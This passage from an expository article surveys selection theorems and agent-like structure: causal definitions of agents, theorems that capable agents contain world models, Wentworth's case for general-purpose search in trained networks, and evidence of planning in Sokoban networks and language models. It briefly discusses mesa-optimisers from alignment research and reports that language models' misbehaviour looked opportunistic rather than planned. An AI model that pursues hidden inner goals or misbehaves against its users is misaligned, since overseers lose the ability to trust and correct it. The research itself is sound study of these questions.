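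Their method uses a causal model, which represents which variables affect which and can predict the results of interventions. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

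0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. The experimenter then changes the setting so that the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse that has had time to learn this will switch to going left. It will also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice now usually sends it the wrong way. These responses show that the mouse's choice depends on what the choice leads to.

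A further test separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, assuming, among other things, that every agent chooses optimally after each intervention.

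By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone swapped its heater for a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't. This approach is closer to Garrabrant's version of the agent-like structure problem, which also counts a program's causal history, than to Wentworth's.

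*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method for depending on how the experimenter draws the model. The algorithm needs extra variables that represent the system's rules, such as how slippery the ice is. The experimenter can draw essentially the same model with or without these variables, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

### Agents that adapt to new environments

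Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know to adapt. Their agent makes one decision after observing some of its environment's variables, and it knows how the environment has changed. Each change alters a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. The agent must also cope with random mixtures of such changes.

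The theorem has two main assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, just as a weather forecast does not affect the weather. The best decision must also vary across environments.

Under these assumptions, if an agent decides optimally after every such change, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that influence its utility. This fails only in finely tuned environments, which make up a negligible share of the possibilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best achievable utility, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to that shortfall, called regret, and the model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with the causal model can work out the best decisions.

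The proof looks for the mixture of changes at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0. The agent learns that with probability *p* something will prevent all rain today, and that otherwise a plane will seed the clouds. If seeding brings rain with probability *r*, carrying the umbrella is worth

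(1 − *p*)(2*r* − 1) − *p*

on average. An agent that stops carrying it once *p* passes 0.375 must be acting as though *r* were 0.8. An observer can thus learn the effect of cloud seeding from the agent's choices, without ever seeing the weather.

Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the Good Regulator theorem. It makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision cannot change the world in ways that matter to the agent, which excludes most of what people usually mean by acting. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop the second assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, does so: *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

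### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities do not change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

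A world model here means a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If *P* is one of the true probabilities and *P̂* is the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's policy, the paper proves that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when *n* = 101 and 0.02 when *n* = 1,001. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works or how it was trained.

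The observer extracts the estimate by offering the agent a kind of bet. The agent must try a certain action in a certain state *n* times, and its first move commits it to betting that the action will lead to a particular next state either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. If the true probability is 0.3 and there are ten attempts, the best agent bets on "more than *r*" when *r* is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most *r*" when *r* is 3 or higher. The value of *r* at which the agent switches gives an estimate of the probability, and more attempts make the estimate more precise.

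The paper also proves that nothing similar holds for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, so an observer can learn nothing about the exact probabilities from the agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data could handle longer goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error was still low and shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem would predict for agents that met the condition.

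The two DeepMind theorems recover different amounts of causal knowledge. Suppose each state consists of two variables, one of which affects the other within the same time step. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which variable affects which. But it would need to know this to adapt when someone intervenes on one of them. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

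### Extensions in 2026

*General agents contain world models* assumes an agent that never randomises and observes its whole environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. An agent that randomises must still encode a model of its environment if δ is below one half. Cifuentes, who works at Dovetail, also shows that simpler goals, each a choice between only two sequences, are enough.

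Nayebi replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a requirement to do well on average, which helps explain the DeepMind experiment. Nayebi's results on hidden state are closer to Wentworth's. When the agent cannot see the true state, different hidden workings may produce identical observations, so an observer cannot always recover them. Nayebi instead proves that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for sufficiently different predictions.

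The argument again uses bets. Suppose an event has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after another, and the agent bets on whether it will happen. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet with the same probabilities in both cases. Whatever those probabilities are, its average chance of winning is 50%, compared with an achievable 75%. An agent that loses less than a third of the achievable success rate must therefore have different memories of the two histories. As in the coin example, this applies only to distinctions that the tasks test.

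### Recovering a model and finding one inside

Wentworth's standard for the agent-like structure problem requires a model inside the system, in a world with hidden state. The table compares the main theorems on these points and lists what each assumes instead of a selection process.

| Result | Where the model is | Hidden state allowed? | In place of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | In the rule from states to outputs | No | Lowest entropy, no needless randomness |
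| Gooder Regulator theorem | In a memory assumed at the start | Yes | Best choices with the least memory |
| Richens and Everitt | Recovered from behaviour | Yes | Low regret after every local change |
| *General agents contain world models* | Recovered from behaviour | No | Near-best success on multi-step goals |
| Nayebi | In the distinctions that memory keeps | Yes | Low average regret on a set of tests |

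None of the theorems describes evolution or training, so someone still has to show that a real selection process would produce agents this good.

The more serious objection is that an agent may contain a structure that matches the world without using it to choose actions. In both DeepMind theorems, the observer's algorithm builds the model from the agent's answers. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that its theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The paper presents its result as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations. But Brooks could accept the theorem, because a policy can contain the information without having a separate part that represents it.

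Testing whether a system uses its model requires changing the model and watching how the system behaves. Richens and Everitt cite such an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the network's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match the altered position.

The behavioural theorems are far from a result about structure, as a lookup table shows. No table could hold an answer for every possible goal, because the number of goals grows too fast with *n*, but the proof in *General agents contain world models* uses only a small set of them. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 attempts per bet, there are 101 × 20 × 5 × 20 = 202,000 bets, and a computer could easily store the answers along with a list of routes between states. An observer could extract an accurate world model from this table, even though the table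 never predicts or plans anything.

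## Search and modules: why selection might produce them, and what trained networks show

No theorem comparable to the world-model results shows that a capable system must contain a search process. The case for expecting search is based on an informal argument by Wentworth and on experiments on the internals of trained networks.

### General-purpose search

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth calls a search process general-purpose if it works for a wide range of goals. He found that many people who doubted that training would produce search were picturing a cruder program that lists whole plans and discards the bad ones. This soon becomes impractical, since a plan with ten choices and ten options for each has ten billion possible versions. If the choices can be settled one at a time, there are only a hundred options to consider.

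Wentworth uses grocery shopping as an example. Because shops are plentiful and free time is scarce, a sensible planner first finds a gap in the calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be. When a reader asked whether filling the gap still means trying out options, Wentworth answered that this is fine for a small subproblem, and that most of the work is reducing the big problem to small ones.

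An efficient search also needs heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look first. These tend to be specialised, so it is not obvious how a general-purpose search could have the right ones for a new problem. Wentworth argues that it can generate them by relaxing constraints. The search ignores some of the problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem.

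In a maze, the constraints to ignore are the walls. Without them, the shortest path from any point to the exit is a straight line, so the search should first explore passages that reduce its straight-line distance to the exit. The real path can never be shorter than that line, so the search can also rule out some branches. If it has found a 20-metre route, it can skip a branch that has already used 15 metres and is still 8 metres from the exit in a straight line, because that route would be at least 23 metres long.

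The same rule works for other starting points and exits. Wentworth expects this to be typical because different goals in one environment share most of their constraints. A system could then learn its heuristics once and use them for many goals.

### Why training might favour it

Wentworth's argument that training will produce such a search has four steps:

1. Training favours compact solutions. The fewer parameters a solution needs, the more of the network's parameters can take any value, so more possible settings of the network implement that solution and training is more likely to find one.
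2. Varied tasks demand generality, and a compact system achieves it with a few general parts instead of many specialised ones.
3. Subproblems are themselves search problems. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might pass through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is the same kind of problem with a different destination.
4. A search part that accepts any destination can handle all of these subproblems, and takes up less room than separate machinery for each. Training should therefore favour a reusable search part.

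The first two steps come from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. The argument assumes that the network's architecture can express a search and that its training is varied enough. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, added that agents often face situations they could not have memorised a response to. If failure is fatal, this selects for generality directly, whether or not general solutions are compact. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this.

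His October 2021 post gives a related argument about timing. A choice fixed during training has to suit every environment the system might meet, while a choice left until run time can depend on what the system observes. Suppose a building has eight exits, only one is unlocked each day, and a sign at the entrance shows which. A robot that reads the sign always gets out, while one that always uses the same exit gets out one day in eight. The Gooder Regulator theorem captures part of this idea, but it uses an imposed memory limit instead of a selection process.

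The robot in this example doesn't need search, however, because a table of eight signs would be enough. Leaving choices until run time favours search only when the possible situations are too many or too unfamiliar for a table.

### Vendrov's objection

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, rejected the first step of the argument. The usual measure of compactness is the length of the shortest program that does the job, which ignores how long the program takes to run. Bogosort, for example, is a very short sorting program, but it is uselessly slow because it shuffles a list at random until the list is in order.

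A neural network has a fixed amount of computation and memory. Vendrov's illustrative figures were 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Whatever the network uses for search is unavailable for a better set of direct rules. Vendrov allowed for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, where direct rules have few shortcuts to exploit. Evolution might also differ from gradient descent, because a genome's limited size favours short descriptions.

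Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed partly because they used the word "search" differently. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best, and thought Wentworth's definition would also cover Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without considering any alternatives. Wentworth replied that his definition excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems. He agreed that brute-force search is wildly inefficient, but pointed to general-purpose ways of finding heuristics and to the recursive structure of search.

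In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Vendrov then conceded that general-purpose heuristic generators were a strong argument for expecting something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses heuristics, to emerge inside trained systems. But Vendrov thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, and not to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

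Vendrov also argued that the compactness argument was wrong because gradient descent finds solutions that generalise by favouring small parameter values, not short descriptions. He reasoned that if most parameters were free to vary, a model like GPT-3 should compress to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice performance collapsed after a reduction of about half. Lucius Bushnaq, another alignment researcher, answered that free directions need not line up with individual parameters, so a network can have many free directions but few parameters that can be deleted. He also had preliminary mathematics suggesting that favouring small parameter values is nearly equivalent to favouring short descriptions. Vendrov agreed that this would be a crux.

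After this exchange, Wentworth's conclusion remains plausible, but his first step is unproved. Guided search is efficient enough to avoid much of Vendrov's objection about computation, but that does not show that gradient descent tends to produce it.

### Broad and robust optima

Wentworth had already suggested a way to turn such arguments into theorems. His October 2021 post proposed studying which of the best designs a selection process can find and keep, whereas most existing selection theorems concern the best possible behaviour.

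A broad optimum still performs well when its own parameters change slightly. Evolution and gradient descent are both unlikely to find a superb design if every small change to it is disastrous. A robust optimum still performs well when its environment changes slightly. Selection favours robust optima because it works from a limited sample of environments, which varies from one round to the next.

Wentworth hoped to show that broad and robust optima are modular, or made of parts with narrow connections between them. If so, a theorem about modules might lead to one about a separate world model, search process and goal. One of his arguments is that modularity leaves many parameters free to vary. If a hundred parameters determine three numbers, and the rest of the system uses only those three, the parameters can generally change in 97 independent ways without affecting anything else. This gives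 a reason to think that modular designs are broad, but a broad design might still not be modular.

Another argument uses the second derivatives of performance at a peak. For two parameters, let *a* and *b* be the curvatures along each one and *c* the interaction between them. The determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

*D* = *ab* − *c*²

Wentworth took a large determinant *D* to indicate a broad peak. Interaction between parameters reduces *D*, so he concluded that peaks are broadest when their parameters hardly interact, as in a modular system.

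The measure is backwards, because the region in which performance stays within a given margin of the best has an area proportional to 1/√*D*. With both curvatures at 2, *D* is 4 without interaction and 3 with an interaction of 1, so the peak with interaction is about 15% broader. The interaction lets a change in one parameter partly cancel a change in the other.

A reader noticed the problem by considering a single parameter, where a larger second derivative means a sharper peak. Wentworth admitted that he had probably made a sign error and that the argument might be exactly wrong. In another comment, a reader proposed using the inverse of the Hessian, whose determinant increases with breadth.

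This repair works only if the diagonal entries of the inverse matrix, rather than the curvatures, stay fixed. If both entries are 0.5, adding an off-diagonal interaction of 0.25 reduces the determinant from 0.25 to about 0.19 and shrinks the region by 13%. The diagonal entries measure how far one parameter can move if the other adjusts to compensate, while the curvatures measure how far it can move alone. Whether modular peaks are broader therefore depends on which quantities stay fixed, and the argument gives no reason to choose the ones that favour modules.

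Charlie Steiner questioned whether breadth explains modules in biology. A small mutation can give an animal a whole extra body segment, which suggests that modules may survive because they make large changes safe rather than because they mask the effects of small ones.

### Experiments on evolved modules

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon reported that changing goals could make evolved networks modular. Their small neural networks took as input a grid four pixels wide and two high, which could contain a certain kind of pattern on the left, on the right, or both. Networks evolved only to detect "left and right" were not modular. When the goal alternated every few generations between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs. When the goal switched, the networks only had to change this final part.

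A team that Wentworth mentored at AI Safety Camp in 2022, whose posts form the sequence *Selection Theorems: Modularity*, tried to reproduce this. Their networks were not modular under either fixed or alternating goals, and changing the mutation rate, population size and selection strategy made no difference. The team used a simpler rule for choosing parents and left out a second experiment with logic circuits, so this was not an exact replication.

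The team's explanation was that alternating between the same two goals may favour networks fine-tuned for that switch. They proposed drawing each goal from a large set with shared subtasks and never repeating one. They also pointed to a 2013 experiment on the same task, in which a limit on the number of connections produced modular networks even with a fixed goal. Those networks adapted faster than tangled ones to a single change of goal. In the team's later experiments with simple networks on this task, modular solutions seemed to be broader optima than tangled ones.

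These results depend on how one measures modularity. The standard score compares the number of connections within modules to the number expected by chance, but two connections can cancel each other out and carry no information. The team found that a network could be significantly modular on one measure and not modular at all on another.

Even if Kashtan and Alon's result holds up, it is evidence for modules but not for search. Each module recognises a pattern, and no part of the network takes in a goal and returns a plan.

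### Planning in a puzzle-playing network

The clearest evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in world model or planning algorithm.

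The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

To test whether the network used these plans, the team built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to favour the long one. After changes to the final layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time and pushed a box along the long route 80.6% of the time. With random changes of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

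Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in a network of the same design:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases it, so that another route can take over.
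4. Where two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased what 59 path-storing channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path-storing channels. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

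Taufeeque and colleagues, who studied a network that plays Sokoban, conclude that mesa-optimisers exist. The network certainly searches, and its search works across different layouts of walls, boxes and targets. But it has only one kind of goal, so this is not general-purpose search.

Its parts are also hard to separate. The weights that extend a path encode where each push would move a box, so they are part of both the world model and the search. The stored paths also act as estimates of how good each move is. As with Flint's planner, it would be difficult to draw a Markov blanket around the search alone.

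The Sokoban case is close to Vendrov's exceptions, because the levels resemble mazes and the network is recurrent. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Planning in language models

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so planning means preparing for a word that comes later. Predicting that word from the model's internal activity doesn't prove that the model is planning, since a probe could also predict the future output of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes information that a probe can detect from sites where changing the activity changes the output.

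Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to produce that word ("forward planning") and to choose earlier words that lead up to it ("backward planning").

One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Suppressing the features for the planned word made correct answers less likely, and strengthening them fixed many mistakes.

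Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had found both kinds of planning. After a line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to it. Changing that representation changed the rhyme and the words before it.

The largest Qwen model rhymed about 60% of the time, and altering its rhyme features made it produce a chosen new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no easier to reach than its original words had. The Qwen models thus showed forward planning in couplets but little backward planning.

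None of this shows that the models have a reusable search component. The models prepare for a particular word, but the experiments do not show them comparing alternative plans or passing different goals to a common planner. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing articles and writing couplets, and they describe the models' planning abilities as "piecemeal".

Both kinds of planning improved with size, and leading models are far larger than these. Training may matter too. During ordinary pre-training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so the mistake doesn't carry over into later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan.

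### Capable models without search

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (March 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that language models can be capable with little agent-like structure. It describes a model as a large collection of short computations that share the same weights and can use one another's outputs, with a quick parallel process picking which ones to run. The author had noticed that models often try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to work out a better one. The models' misbehaviour also looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

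The main difficulty, which the author acknowledges, is chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. It allows much longer computations than a single pass through the network. The author thought general-purpose search would still be hard, because the model would have to squeeze each step into a single token, which carries about ten bits.

Commenters replied that a model can also use its internal activity at earlier positions in the text, which holds far more than ten bits. But that activity can feed only into later layers, so a chain of such steps can't be longer than the number of layers, roughly a hundred. David Mannheim added that people also have small short-term memories and mostly rely on shallow heuristics, yet still pursue goals.

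Another commenter suggested why gradient descent might produce shallower systems than evolution did. Evolution tests a random mutation over a whole lifetime, so a general ability gains an advantage each time it proves useful. Gradient descent adjusts weights to do better on individual training examples, which may favour narrow fixes.

The post reports no experiments on the inside of a model, so it offers only a hypothesis that search is absent. If the hypothesis is right, any extended search takes place in the loop between the network and the text it writes. Whether such a model has agent-like structure would then depend on whether the text counts as part of the system.

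### Using selection theorems to interpret networks

Findings about one network do not carry over easily to another. Hanna and Ameisen studied a single family of models, partly because their method needs auxiliary networks trained for each model, and few suitable ones existed for other models. Wentworth had earlier proposed selection theorems as a way to make cumulative progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

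Wentworth proposes that a researcher first find a structure in one network, such as a circuit that filters images in a certain way. The researcher would then use a selection theorem to identify the feature of the training environment that favoured this structure. From that feature, the researcher could use the theorem to predict the corresponding structure in another network trained in a similar environment, even one with a different architecture. Wentworth thinks that searching two networks for matching structures would be computationally hopeless without a theorem to narrow the search.

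The necessary theorems do not exist. Wentworth expected the first ones to cover simple concepts, with results about internal search coming much later. Without them, researchers can still change a network's training environment and see whether a structure appears again. In a more limited test, Taufeeque and colleagues found the same path-building mechanisms in four more networks, all of which had the same architecture and had learned the same game.
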